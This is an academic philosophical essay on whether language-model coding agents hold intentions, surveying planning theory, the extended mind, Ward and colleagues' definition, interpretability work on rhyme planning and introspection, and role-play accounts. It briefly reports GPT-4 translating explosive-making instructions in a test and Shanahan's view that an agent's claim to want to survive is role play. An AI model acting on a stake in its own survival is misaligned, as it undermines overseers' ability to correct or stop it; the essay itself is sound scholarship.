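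They conclude that the language-model "agents" of the time were not yet agents. Their example is Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4 that could search the web, read documentation, run code and operate laboratory equipment. It could carry out a chemical reaction on request with little help, but its memory was reset after each experiment, so it built up no history that could give rise to new goals. They think the Smallville characters do fit their account inside the simulation, because the guests formed new plans in response to what had happened to them.

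A defender of the whole-agent view can reply that engineers have since supplied some of what Coscientist lacked. Coding agents can keep notes from one session to the next and write themselves new tools, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil expected that systems meeting their conditions would soon appear. The defender can also argue that agency or desire may require having one's own goals even if intention does not. The employee who files a report because her manager asked still intends to file it. The user told the coding agent to move the service and keep it working, but the agent worked out for itself that the client would need an update. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil might call the update a mere means to a goal that someone else supplied, but most of what people intend on an ordinary working day fits that description too.

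### What the model contributes

If the program and the files supply so much, the model might not need attitudes of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say it is unclear whether a bare model has desires stable enough to make it an agent. Goldstein and Levinstein, who examine models more closely, are much more confident about what models represent than about what models are disposed to do.

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that models represent the world. In one example, researchers trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. They then trained a probe, a separate program that reads a model's activations and guesses some fact from them. The probe identified whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. Its accuracy alone did not show that the model used this information,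 so the researchers edited the activations to change the contents of a square. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which showed that it did. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models meet the conditions of several theories of representation, although they also cite evidence that Othello play depends partly on a collection of rules of thumb.

A system could represent every square on the board without trying to win. Whether models have stable enough dispositions to act is, for Goldstein and Levinstein, an open question. They find the most striking evidence in coding agents, which divide a large task into smaller ones, test their work and try again when a plan fails. These agents often write a plan as a list of bullet points and then follow it, and Goldstein and Levinstein say that it seems natural to describe the current plan as an intention. But they also raise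 three difficulties:

- The agent's goals come from the user's prompt.
- Each session starts from a blank slate, so the agent doesn't build up a lasting set of beliefs.
- Pretraining, fine-tuning, standing instructions and the user's requests all shape the agent's behaviour, and there is no clear order of priority among them.

The employee's case weakens the difficulty about goals, at least for intention. Memory files reduce the difficulty about blank slates, though it is unclear whether a file can count as the agent's own memory. The lack of a clear order of priority among influences is a more serious problem for attributing intentions to the agent. If small changes of wording determine which influence prevails, an agent may abandon its plan when nothing relevant has changed, which the stability of intentions rules out.

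Evidence of representation can't settle this. A probe might show that a model represents the client, the migration and even the words "update the client after the migration", but the second agent, which deletes the interface, could represent all of these equally well.

### A notebook for the agent

Most of an agent's plan persists as text outside the model. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that text outside a person's head can be part of her mind. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of everything he needs to remember. When he wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in it. Another character, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

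Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because it is constantly available to him, he can easily get at the information in it, and he automatically endorses what he finds there. They don't think every handy source of information qualifies. A task list can be tested against the same three conditions.

Otto's notebook is constantly available to him, and he rarely acts on a matter it covers without consulting it. A task list in the context meets this condition even better, since the model processes it on every call. After a compaction, the list may survive only on disk. It is still something like Otto's notebook if the agent's scaffold always reloads it, but much less so if the model has to open the file itself, because it may then act without consulting the list.

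**Ready access.** An agent can open a file almost instantly, but finding the right part of a long record can be harder. Smallville characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory, or only part of the right one. A short task list should cause fewer problems than a record of everything that has happened to the agent.

Otto meets the condition of automatic endorsement because he trusts his notebook as Inga trusts her memory. An agent's context contains its own list along with the user's messages, web pages, the output of commands and notes from other agents. Automatically endorsing all of that would be dangerous, so to meet the condition the agent would have to treat its own list differently from the rest. Endorsing a plan also differs from endorsing a fact. Otto endorses the address by taking it to be true. An agent that reads "update the client" endorses the plan by treating the matter as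 settled unless a good reason to reconsider comes up, not merely by believing that someone wrote this.

Clark and Chalmers are less sure about a further condition, that Otto endorsed the information in the past and that it is in the notebook for that reason. This condition would exclude an entry that a user or another agent had added. It would also exclude much of a shared task list, since an agent may pick up a task it has never seen before.

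So there is a fairly good case for counting a private list that the scaffold loads on every call as part of the agent, and a weak case for counting a shared list on disk. But the argument can't show that the agent has a mind. Otto already wants to see an exhibition, and can decide to go, before anyone asks whether his notebook is part of his mind. Clark and Chalmers's conditions help us work out where a mind stops, but we need a separate argument, such as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's, to show that there is one.

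### The model, the run or the run with its files

If the agent as a whole intends to update the client, we still need to know what the whole consists of. One candidate is the model, meaning the trained weights. But the same weights may be serving thousands of users at once, and one run may be planning to keep an interface while another, working on the same service, is planning to delete it. If both plans were the model's intentions, the model would be badly inconsistent, even though neither run need have made a mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the related problem that small changes in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. They suggest that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind this varied behavior. Even if they are right, every run would have that goal, so we couldn't use it to identify which runs intend to update a client.

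They also suggest that each session with a model creates a separate agent. If you ask a model for poetry one day and play chess with it the next, the chess player wants to beat you and has no interest in poetry. This removes the inconsistency, because the two plans about the interface belong to different agents. But it also makes agents short-lived. If a session ends before the migration does, its intention to update the client ends too. A later session that finds the entry is like a new employee reading her predecessor's list. She may decide to do what it says, but then she forms a new intention, and the old one hasn't persisted.

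Counting the files as part of the agent lets an intention last from one session to the next, which suits future-directed intention better. But files are easy to copy, and this has odd consequences. Suppose an engineer loads the same log into two new runs. Each has an equal claim to be the agent that planned the update, although the client needs updating only once. The engineer might also keep the files but replace the model with a newer one. If the model is like the agent's cerebral cortex, this change is much more drastic than a night's sleep, and it is doubtful whether the agent is still the same one afterward.

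The choice of bearer affects how many parties there are to an intention. Two coding agents that run on the same model are two parties if each run is a bearer, but only one if the model is the bearer, and one party cannot share an intention with itself. If each run includes its files and both use one task list, their minds overlap, and an entry on the list might count as an intention of both even if neither has responded to the other. The most workable answer seems to be that the bearer is a run together with the files that only it controls. A shared list would then be something the agents use to coordinate, like a noticeboard.

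Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a condition that complicates matters further. A puppet might behave in ways as complex as any person's, but nobody thinks that it has beliefs. They explain this by saying that everything the puppet does results from the puppeteer's thoughts about what the puppet is doing. For the same reason, they deny beliefs to characters in a novel, and to companies, whose every action depends on what some employee thinks about that action. A coding agent is not its user's puppet in this sense, since the user usually has no thoughts about the individual commands it runs. (Whether its plan merely expresses the user's intention is a separate dispute.)

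However, the model may be controlling the agent like a puppeteer. In Smallville, the program gave the model a description of Isabella and her memories, and the model produced her plan. By Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own condition, Isabella has no beliefs if her behaviour results from the model's beliefs about what she will do. They can avoid this result if the bare model has no beliefs, and their doubts about whether it has desires lend some support to that view. But stronger evidence that models have minds would then weaken the case that the characters they play have minds. The problem affects coding agents less because they don't usually have a character distinct from the assistant that the model was trained to be.

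### Intending an outcome

Detecting intentions from behaviour would be simpler, because we wouldn't first have to decide which part of the system has them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that allows this. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent, were that other action guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Suppose Alice waters her plants, but would be just as happy not to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Then she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

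Suppose moving the data is worth 10 points to the first coding agent. Running the migration takes time, which subtracts 2 points, and slows the service down for an hour, which subtracts another point. Migrating is therefore worth 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 points, and leaving the database alone is worth 0.

| What is guaranteed | Value of migrating | Value of leaving the database alone | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
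| Nothing | 7 | 0 | |
| The data will move either way | 7 | 10 | Yes |
| The service will slow down either way | 7 | −1 | No |

The agent intends to move the data, because it would do better to leave the database alone if the data were going to move anyway. The slowdown is only a side effect, because the agent would have no reason to stop if the slowdown were guaranteed.

Some actions have several purposes, none of which is decisive. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 points and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she donated, keeping the money would be worth only 4, but if two were guaranteed, it would be worth 8. The full definition therefore uses a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed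 together, would make the alternative at least as good. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set, so Alice intends them all. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which comes with the donation but makes no difference to her.

An observer usually doesn't know what an agent values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice, however the experimenter changes its situation, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

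They tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by instructing it to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It dropped the hints when the user's question already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the question mentioned an apple instead. So it stopped only for the outcome it had been told to bring about, not for the mention of any fruit.

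Another test went less well. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural version implies that GPT-4 had been translating in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm. Adding words to a prompt to guarantee an outcome may change other things as well, but experimenters often have no other convenient way to guarantee an outcome when testing language models. The tests were also single conversations, so they illustrate the method better than they establish what GPT-4 intended.

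The behavioural version applies to thermostats too. A thermostat turns on the boiler when a room gets cold, and leaves it off if a fire is keeping the room warm, so it seems to intend that the room be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may cover "a very broad range of systems", and say the definition is more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent. A thermostat fits that model badly because it will go on calling for heat indefinitely if the boiler breaks, whereas a coding agent will usually try something else if a command fails.

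The planning theory excludes thermostats more easily than Ward and colleagues' definition does, because thermostats have no plans to keep or to filter options with. The video-game player with two targets also shows that the definition requires less than the planning theory. Whichever target he hits, he would have had no reason to aim at it if the hit had been guaranteed, so by the definition he intended that hit, though Bratman denies that he did.

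Ward and colleagues say they are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, which is distinct from an intention for the future. In the coding example, the first agent tests some unrelated code while the migration runs, which is worth 2 points to it. It expects to update the client later whether or not it runs the tests, and the update is worth 10 points minus 1 for effort, or 9. Testing now is worth 2 + 9 = 11 in total, and not testing is worth 9. If someone else were certain to update the client, the agent would be spared the effort, but not testing would still be worth only 10. So the agent isn't running the tests with the intention of updating the client. This result is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the agent intends to update the client later, because nothing the agent is doing now is for the sake of that update.

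In an appendix, Ward and colleagues say they can capture commitment to future actions by applying the definition to an agent's choice of policy, a rule that assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. The policy "test now and update the client later" is worth 11. The policy "test now and never update the client" is worth 2, but it would be worth 12 if the update were guaranteed, so the later update now counts as intended.

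This works only because Ward and colleagues treat the agent as choosing its whole policy at the start. They restrict their mathematics to a single decision and leave sequences of decisions to later work. A real agent makes a new decision on every call, and may make hundreds between planning the update and carrying it out. A policy also specifies what to do in every situation, whereas Bratman's plans are useful partly because they leave so much open. An agent that settles on the update in advance and keeps to it might follow the same policy as one that settles nothing in advance, works out the best action afresh on every call, and happens to reach the same answer each time. The definition would then ascribe the same intentions to both.

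## The view that models contain intention-like states without commitment

Ward and colleagues' definition lets us ascribe an intention to an agent without looking inside it. In his preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, instead compares human intentions with two kinds of state that researchers have found in models' activations. According to the preprint's abstract on PhilPeople, these states resemble intentions in many respects but differ from them in important ways. Williams told the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that they probably fall furthest short on commitment. If he is right, a model can represent what it is about to write, and that representation can steer its output, without the model having committed to writing it.

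### Five marks of an intention

Williams uses five marks, and he leans heavily on Bratman for the last two:

- Directive function: a belief that there is beer in the fridge should fit the fridge, whereas an intention to put beer in the fridge should lead to a change in the fridge.
- Distance in time: a person can intend to click her fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
- Abstraction: a dancer may intend an exact series of movements, but someone who intends to get a well-paid job leaves open which job, when and how.
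- Commitment: an intention settles on one option and is stable.
- Planning: an intention calls for means and filters further plans.

Williams doubts that the question of whether models have intentions has a yes-or-no answer, since a state might have some of these marks and lack others, and he doesn't offer them as a definition. On the planning theory, though, commitment counts for more than the other marks. A desire can also be directive, abstract and about the distant future, so a state with every mark except commitment would be hard to tell from a strong desire.

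The marks of intention also depend on one another. Nobody gets far in planning how to reach an end she hasn't settled on, so reasons to doubt that models have commitments may also be reasons to doubt that they plan.

### Function vectors

Given the pairs rich–poor, young–old and big–small, and then the word "up", a language model can answer "down" without being told that the task is to find opposites. Eric Todd and colleagues looked for the state inside the model that carries information about the task from the examples to the answer.

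The models they studied contain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. As Friedman and Duede explain, the researchers identified the heads that contributed most to success at a task, averaged each head's output over many examples of that task, and added up the averages. For k heads with average outputs ā₁ to āₖ, the function vector is

v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₖ

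Averaging removes most of what is specific to one prompt, such as the word "up", and keeps the task the prompts share.

The researchers then gave a model the single word "common", with no examples, and injected the antonym vector as the model processed it. The model produced "rare". Other tasks, such as translating English words into Spanish or naming a country's capital, have their own vectors. Each vector works across many prompts, so it seems to represent the task rather than a particular answer.

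A function vector is like an intention in that it represents something the model can do and causes the model to do it, but it takes effect immediately. An intention to update the client after the migration has to stay in place for hours without causing the update, and then cause it at the right time. The "common" experiment doesn't test for a state like this.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The other states come from work that Anthropic published in 2025 on how its model Claude writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have chosen each word as it came and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written towards it.

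To find out, the researchers built a simplified copy of the model. They replaced some of its parts with cross-layer transcoders, trained to give the same outputs for the same inputs with far fewer active elements. This makes it easier to pick out features, which are pieces of the model's activity that a person can interpret. Many features respond to the input, such as a sentence with a positive tone. Output features instead make the model more likely to produce a certain output. The researchers' findings from the copy apply to Claude only to the extent that the copy works as Claude does.

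At the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second, an output feature for "rabbit" was active. The second line was likely to end in "rabbit" when the feature was active, and suppressing the feature made that ending unlikely. Williams adds that the feature helped to produce the words leading up to it, "His hunger was like a starving". This fits the steering experiments of Maar and colleagues, which changed both a rhyme and the words before it.

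The "rabbit" feature seems to be caused by another feature that is also directed at the output. In the researchers' proposed circuit, a feature for producing a word that rhymes with "it" activates features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it". Williams compares this to means-end reasoning, because a representation of an end activates representations of ways to achieve it.

### Williams's verdict

Williams finds some evidence of directive function in both kinds of state, since both cause the outputs they represent. But philosophers use "function" in two ways. In a thin sense, the function of a part is whatever it contributes to the behaviour of the whole. In a richer sense, its function is the effect that explains why the part is there. Pumping blood is the heart's function in this richer sense, because animals have hearts as a result of pumping blood having helped their ancestors.

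The richer sense is hard to apply to models that have only learned to predict the next token of existing texts, because such a model wrote nothing during training. If it has a "rabbit" feature, the feature may have developed because it helped predict how other people's poems continue, and making the model write "rabbit" would be a by-product. Training that rewards a model for text it generated could give a feature the richer kind of function. Friedman and Duede report that Williams finds this plausible for certain models. Coding agents seem good candidates, since developers commonly train them by having them attempt tasks.

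A feature's role may also depend on when it is active. A model processes the whole prompt before producing any text, so a feature active during this phase isn't yet producing output and may only describe what the model has read. The same feature might direct the model's output a moment later. In an agent that spends most of a run reading files and command results, active features may often be only descriptive.

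Williams thinks the case for distance in time and for abstraction is fairly strong, but he asks how far each extends. Friedman and Duede say the evidence covers content at least ten tokens ahead, which is about a line of verse. Williams takes this only as a sign that longer distances are possible.

The output features are better evidence of planning than function vectors are, because the research on function vectors didn't examine how one vector affects another. The "rabbit" feature constrains the words that lead up to that word, and the rhyme feature narrows the choice of ending. The constraint isn't strict, however, since the "rabbit" feature doesn't rule out "habit".

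This is also why Williams finds commitment the weakest of the five. At the end of the first line, features for several endings are active together, and each has some influence on both the final word and the words before it. An intention would commit the model to one ending, but Williams says that these features only *bias* it towards different endings.

He allows that researchers might find another representation that makes the choice. But he suspects the problem is more fundamental, because these networks always have many features active at once, and biasing the output may be good enough for their tasks. His argument is about the settling part of commitment. A couplet is too short to reveal much about the other part, resistance to reconsideration.

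### Whether chance is the problem

In the interview, the host suggests that sampling explains the lack of commitment, since the same features can lead to different endings on different runs. To see how far this is right, it helps to look at how the draw works. The model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

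T is the temperature, a setting that developers choose. Suppose that "rabbit" scores 1 and "habit" scores 0, and ignore every other word.

| Temperature | Chance of "rabbit" | Chance of "habit" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

Temperature affects the output only after the model has computed its scores, so the activations behind this draw are the same in every row. If they contain no commitment at a temperature of 1, they contain none near 0 either, even though the line now ends in "rabbit" almost every time. Chance therefore doesn't count against commitment. A woman who tosses a coin to choose between two holidays and then books one is committed to it. Williams's argument has to rest on the fact that the rival features act together and nothing in the model decides between them.

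### Keeping a fallback

Friedman and Duede think that Williams takes too strict a view of commitment. They cite recent philosophy of action that describes people as "sophisticated Plan B reasoners", who keep attractive alternatives open while carrying out their plans. Someone who intends to travel home by train might book a hotel near both the railway station and the coach stop, in case of a strike. She doesn't intend to take the coach, but the possibility affects how she carries out her plan. Likewise, Claude may have been committed to ending a line with "rabbit" even though "habit" influenced the line.

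This weakens Williams's inference, but the comparison is imperfect. The traveller buys a train ticket and will take the coach only if the trains stop running. On Williams's description, however, the "rabbit" and "habit" features influence the line at the same time, and some runs end with "habit" even though nothing has ruled out "rabbit". The reply would be more convincing if "habit" gained influence only after some earlier word had made "rabbit" a poor ending.

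Friedman and Duede argue that studying features in isolation can't show whether Claude reasons about fallbacks, though they don't insist that it does. They make a similar point about belief. People sometimes *accept* a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a builder might assume the worst about a beam whose strength she hasn't checked. Accepting and believing can both guide action, so a probe that detects which statements a model treats as true may not distinguish them. Researchers would have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes to tell them apart. Similarly, detecting a "rabbit" feature doesn't show whether "rabbit" is a plan, a fallback or just a word that fits.

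### Settling the matter in writing

The activations may keep several endings open, but sampling the first words of a line can nearly settle which ending Claude will write. Suppose, as in Williams's illustration, that seven runs in ten end in "rabbit" and the rest in "habit". Suppose also that half of the "rabbit" lines begin "His hunger was like a starving", but only one in a hundred of the "habit" lines do. In 1,000 runs, 350 "rabbit" lines and 3 "habit" lines will have this beginning. Once Claude has written those words, the chance that it will finish with "rabbit" is 350/353, or about 99 per cent.

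*Intention Collapse* (2026) gives a general account of the step from activations to text. It calls the model's condition before it produces any output an "intention state", I = f(x, H), where x is the input and H stands for other material such as caches and retrieved memories. A "collapse operator" then turns this state into a single text and discards most of what the state contained. The paper proposes to measure the state's uncertainty, its effective number of dimensions, and how much information can be recovered from it. This use of "intention" is much looser than Bratman's, because the state may include every ending the model could still produce. On the planning theory, the state before the collapse looks more like deliberation, and if anything amounts to forming an intention, it is the collapse.

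Perhaps, then, Williams should have looked for commitment in the sampled text instead. This suggestion doesn't help much with the poem. "A starving habit" makes little sense, so the first words of the line would lead anyone finishing it towards "rabbit", including a second poet who took over at that point and had never committed herself to anything.

The coding agent is a better case. Sampling selected the order of work when the agent wrote "update the client after the migration", but the other order would still make sense after that entry, unlike the alternative after half a line of verse. The agent could update the client in its next command, and the transcript would read as though it had changed its mind. If it waits even though its scaffold doesn't force it to, something in the model must be giving the entry special weight. The commitment would then lie partly in the record, which preserves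 the chosen option, and partly in the model's disposition to treat that option as settled.

Williams could accept all this, since his verdict is about representations inside models, whereas the suggestion places commitment in the run and its files. That supports the view that the agent as a whole has intentions. He could also object that the entry only adds one more bias, which raises the scores of some commands at each later step while other influences raise the scores of others, and that nothing is ever settled.

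That objection needs care, because people's intentions don't guarantee their actions either. The stability test could distinguish commitment from bias here, since a slightly better option should often change the agent's choice if the entry is only one consideration among several. Finding out whether agents follow their written plans at all would require experiments on agents rather than evidence from a couplet.

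Placing commitment in the record raises a further difficulty. An experimenter could change the entry to "update the client before the migration" between two calls. If the agent followed the altered entry just as readily, the text would clearly be controlling what it did, but the agent would look more like someone following a note than someone keeping to her own decision. It would help to know whether a model can distinguish words it was going to write from words somebody else has inserted.

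### Words that a model did not choose

Anthropic tested this in 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked which word came to mind. They then prefilled Claude's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", so that the conversation continued as if Claude had written it. In the next turn, they asked whether Claude had meant to say the word, and Claude typically replied that it was an accident.

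It could have reached this answer by reading the conversation again and working out that "bread" was an unlikely reply. Alternatively, it could have drawn on its own earlier activations, which contained a prediction of what it was about to say. To separate these explanations, the researchers changed the activations and left the text alone. They first recorded the activations that followed the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words:

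v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

They then reran the conversation and added this vector to the activations at a point *before* the prefilled answer. Claude now tended to say it had meant to say "bread". It even made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

The researchers repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether each reply treated the word as an accident. For comparison, they ran trials with no injection and trials with an unrelated concept injected. They also tested whether Claude could still copy out the original sentence, to check that the injection hadn't simply overwritten it. They found no similar effect when they injected the vector after the prefilled word, during the question about it, so the effect depended on what the activations contained before the word appeared. The effect was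 strongest in Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models they tested, and in Opus 4.1 it peaked slightly past the middle of the network's layers.

So the model's earlier state can help determine whether it later treats a word as its own. The written record therefore seems less sufficient by itself, because the model may not treat text as its own even when the text is in the right place and under the right speaker's name.

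The experiment doesn't show that the model had settled on a word, though. The vector comes from a prompt that makes the model ready to talk about bread. Having bread in mind is different from having decided to say "bread". The researchers call the earlier state an intention, but in the poem the features for "rabbit" and "habit" are both present before either word appears. An experimenter could prefill each ending in turn and ask Claude whether it had meant that word. If Claude claimed "habit" as readily as "rabbit", the test would be detecting candidate words rather than the model's choice.

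Models also report on their activations unreliably. In a separate experiment, the researchers told Claude that they might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. With the injection at the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A model's statement that it intended something is therefore weak evidence by itself that it did, especially since it may invent the reasons it gives.

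Another of these experiments tested something a little closer to an intention that lasts through other work. The researchers told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. On average, the models' activations represented aquariums more strongly than when the models were told *not* to think about them, and a promised reward for thinking about them had a similar effect. So models can keep something active while they write about something else. But unlike an intention to update the client, the thought of aquariums didn't have to lead to any later action.

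### Finding a goal on a grid

All these experiments use single words or short replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies an agent that must take a series of actions to reach a goal in a two-dimensional grid. The researchers vary the size of the grid, the number of obstacles and the structure of the goals. They compare the agent's moves with an optimal policy and also analyse the model's internal representations.

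The agent's performance depended on the task's difficulty. It held up when the researchers altered a task without changing its difficulty, and when there was more than one goal. An agent that had only learned some superficial pattern might have done worse after such a change.

Analysing an agent's representations as well as its behaviour could help to explain its mistakes. An agent that takes a wrong turn may have lost track of where the goal is, or it may represent the goal correctly and choose a bad route. Behaviour alone often fits both explanations. But even an accurate reading of the goal and the next few moves would not show whether the agent is committed to them, since it might be making a new choice at every square.

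A change to the grid could show whether the agent keeps to a plan. Suppose there are two ways round an obstacle, north and south, and each takes 8 steps. After one step north, the agent has 7 steps left on that route, while going back and taking the southern one would take 9, so even an agent without a plan has reason to go on. The experimenter then adds a wall that makes the northern route 2 steps longer, so that both options take 9 steps. An agent that chooses afresh at each square has no reason to prefer either and might turn back about half the time, whereas an agent with a stable plan should usually carry on north. If researchers could also decode the route from the agent's activations, they could check whether the southern route stayed active, as "habit" did.

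### Intentions good enough for art

Williams also co-wrote *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, which reaches a more generous conclusion. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the paper examines the argument that AI models can't author artworks because authorship requires intentions and current models have none. It distinguishes three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for authorship, and presents evidence that all three may arise in at least some generative models. Williams and his co-authors conclude that a lack of intentions probably isn't what prevents models from being artists, if anything still does.

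This seems to conflict with Williams's mixed verdict on language models, but the two papers use different standards. The preprint compares particular representations with the whole role that intentions play in human planning. The paper on art considers only what authorship requires, covers generative models more broadly, and claims only that the relevant intentions *may* arise. A painter can intend a picture to be gloomy while she is still considering several ideas for the foreground. If authorship requires no more than that, Claude could still be the author of its couplet even though the "rabbit" feature didn't exclude "habit". The second coding agent needs more than that from the first, because it is about to delete an interface on the assumption that the client update will happen.

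## The view that written plans only describe behaviour

On the most sceptical view of language-model agents, the entry "update the client after the migration" is a forecast that looks like a plan. The second coding agent might still be right to expect the client update, even if no agent intends to make it.

People reach this view in different ways. Some doubt that written plans produce actions, even in people. Others think a language model writes a character's lines, so the plan belongs to the character. One could also accept that the plan is real but attribute it to the user.

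### Plans as maps

In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 thesis published as a book in 1987, Suchman studied people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system's design assumed that people act by carrying out plans in their heads, and Suchman thought this was wrong.

Suchman begins by comparing two navigators. A European charts a course and relates every move to it, and when something unexpected happens, he alters the plan before he responds. A navigator from Truk, a group of islands in the Pacific, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the boat. He can point to the island at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman claims that all action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, whether or not anyone has planned it.

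If plans only describe behaviour, we need to know why people seem to follow them. Suchman answers that plans have to be vague beforehand because nobody can foresee the circumstances, and that people looking back leave out the improvising and describe what they did as carrying out the plan. She compares a plan to a map, which leaves out most of the terrain and which a traveller still has to match to what is in front of her.

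The entry about the client also leaves out nearly all the details, such as which files to change and what to do if a test fails, so the model has to work them out from the latest output. An engineer who later compares the log with the task list may see a long series of improvised repairs as the model carrying out a single item.

Observers can find plans where there are none. In an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, which Suchman describes, students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but the students found coherent advice in them. When an answer contradicted an earlier one, they decided that the counsellor had changed his mind or had some deeper purpose. An engineer who reads an agent's log alongside its task list could easily read a plan into the agent's actions in the same way.

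In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) defend planning against Suchman. Her example is a canoeist who plans a route through rapids but abandons it once she is in the water and relies on her skills. They reply that anyone likely to have to abandon her plan would be foolish to attempt the rapids. More importantly, they argue that a plan is a strategy that determines each step in the light of current information, rather than a fixed sequence of actions. On this view, a good plan for the rapids includes ways of recovering if the canoe goes off course.

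This is a good defence of planning but a weaker defence of the task list. If a plan is a stored strategy for responding to circumstances, most of the coding agent's strategy for database work is in its trained weights, and the task-list entry adds little to it. Clancey (1993) replied that Vera and Simon had made a category error, because what goes on in the nervous system is not similar in kind to the symbols that people create. Language-model agents complicate this dispute because their written plans, unlike a person's diary, are direct inputs to the computation, but the resulting activations are not sentences on a list.

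Bratman's theory provides a better reply. Suchman is attacking plans that are supposed to settle conduct in detail, whereas Bratman's plans are partial and open to revision. The lecturer in his example hasn't decided how to get to the bookshop, so she will have to improvise, but she will still be carrying out her plan. The Trukese navigator also has a plan in this sense, because he has settled on an island and everything he does at sea is aimed at reaching it. Thomas Gladwin, whose account of the navigators Suchman uses, wrote that they do no planning "unless the intention to proceed to a particular island can be considered a plan", which it is on Bratman's theory.

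Improvisation is therefore no evidence that an agent lacks intentions. Suchman's point about reconstruction is harder to answer, because a log can fit a task list even if the list had no effect. Researchers have begun to test this on records of coding sessions. But her view doesn't require that plans have no effect. *Plans, Scripts, and Other Ordering Devices* (2012), a chapter in the second edition of her book, treats plans as artefacts and recommends studying how people use and contest them. A plan may influence what someone does without controlling it, just as a wrong map may lead a traveller to the wrong place.

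### A planner's lines

The role-play argument is specific to language models. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts from the fact that a model learns to continue human text. If the prompt describes a helpful assistant, a plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would write. A coding agent's prompt describes something like a capable engineer, and capable engineers write "I will update the client after the migration". On this view, the "I" is the engineer the prompt describes, just as a vow of revenge in a play is the character's and not the actor's.

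An actor also has intentions of his own, such as catching the last train home. But Shanahan and colleagues say that a dialogue agent is "role-play all the way down", and that the model has no agency, beliefs or goals of its own.

They also deny that the agent commits itself to a single character, and they illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who is asked to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A language model instead makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones. If 1,000 objects are possible at the start and each answer rules out half, about 31 still fit after five answers, and the model has chosen none of them. If the player then gives up, asks what the object was, and regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers.

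An engineer could test for a plan in the same way. Before the coding agent writes its task list, she could ask what it will do about the client and generate the reply twenty times. If the replies varied widely, she would have reason to doubt that it already had a plan. But Shanahan and colleagues note that the problem with the game is easy to fix, since the agent could record an object in a monologue hidden from the player. A task list is a similar record. So the example counts against the agent having a plan before it writes one, but not against its having one afterwards.

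Their paper is also mainly about base models, which lack the further training that coding agents get. It is less plausible that a model rewarded for completing tasks writes a plan only because a human engineer would have written one, although the extra training doesn't prove that the plan is its own.

A harder question is whether playing a role with real tools for many hours differs from having the plan. When an actress playing a surgeon announces that she will operate on Thursday, nobody needs to prepare for surgery. But an impostor who played the same role in a real hospital, booked the operating theatre and operated on Thursday would have intended to operate, even if she was pretending about much else. The coding agent resembles the impostor because the client changes when the agent carries out the update. Shanahan and colleagues accept that when role play affects the world, the distinction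 between really acting for oneself and only playing at it starts to look "a little moot".

Shanahan (2024) goes further in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, where he considers an agent that makes plans on a user's behalf and carries them out by sending emails and buying things. In this narrow context, he says, "there is little to distinguish role play from authenticity", and he describes such an agent as fulfilling its intentions. But he says these intentions don't reflect needs or desires of its own, because it has none. If it claims to want to survive, he considers that mere role play, since it has no body, personal history or autobiographical memory. He thinks a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might narrow this gap, and coding agents' memory files are a step in that direction. His later view is therefore much more sceptical about an agent's desires than about its intentions.

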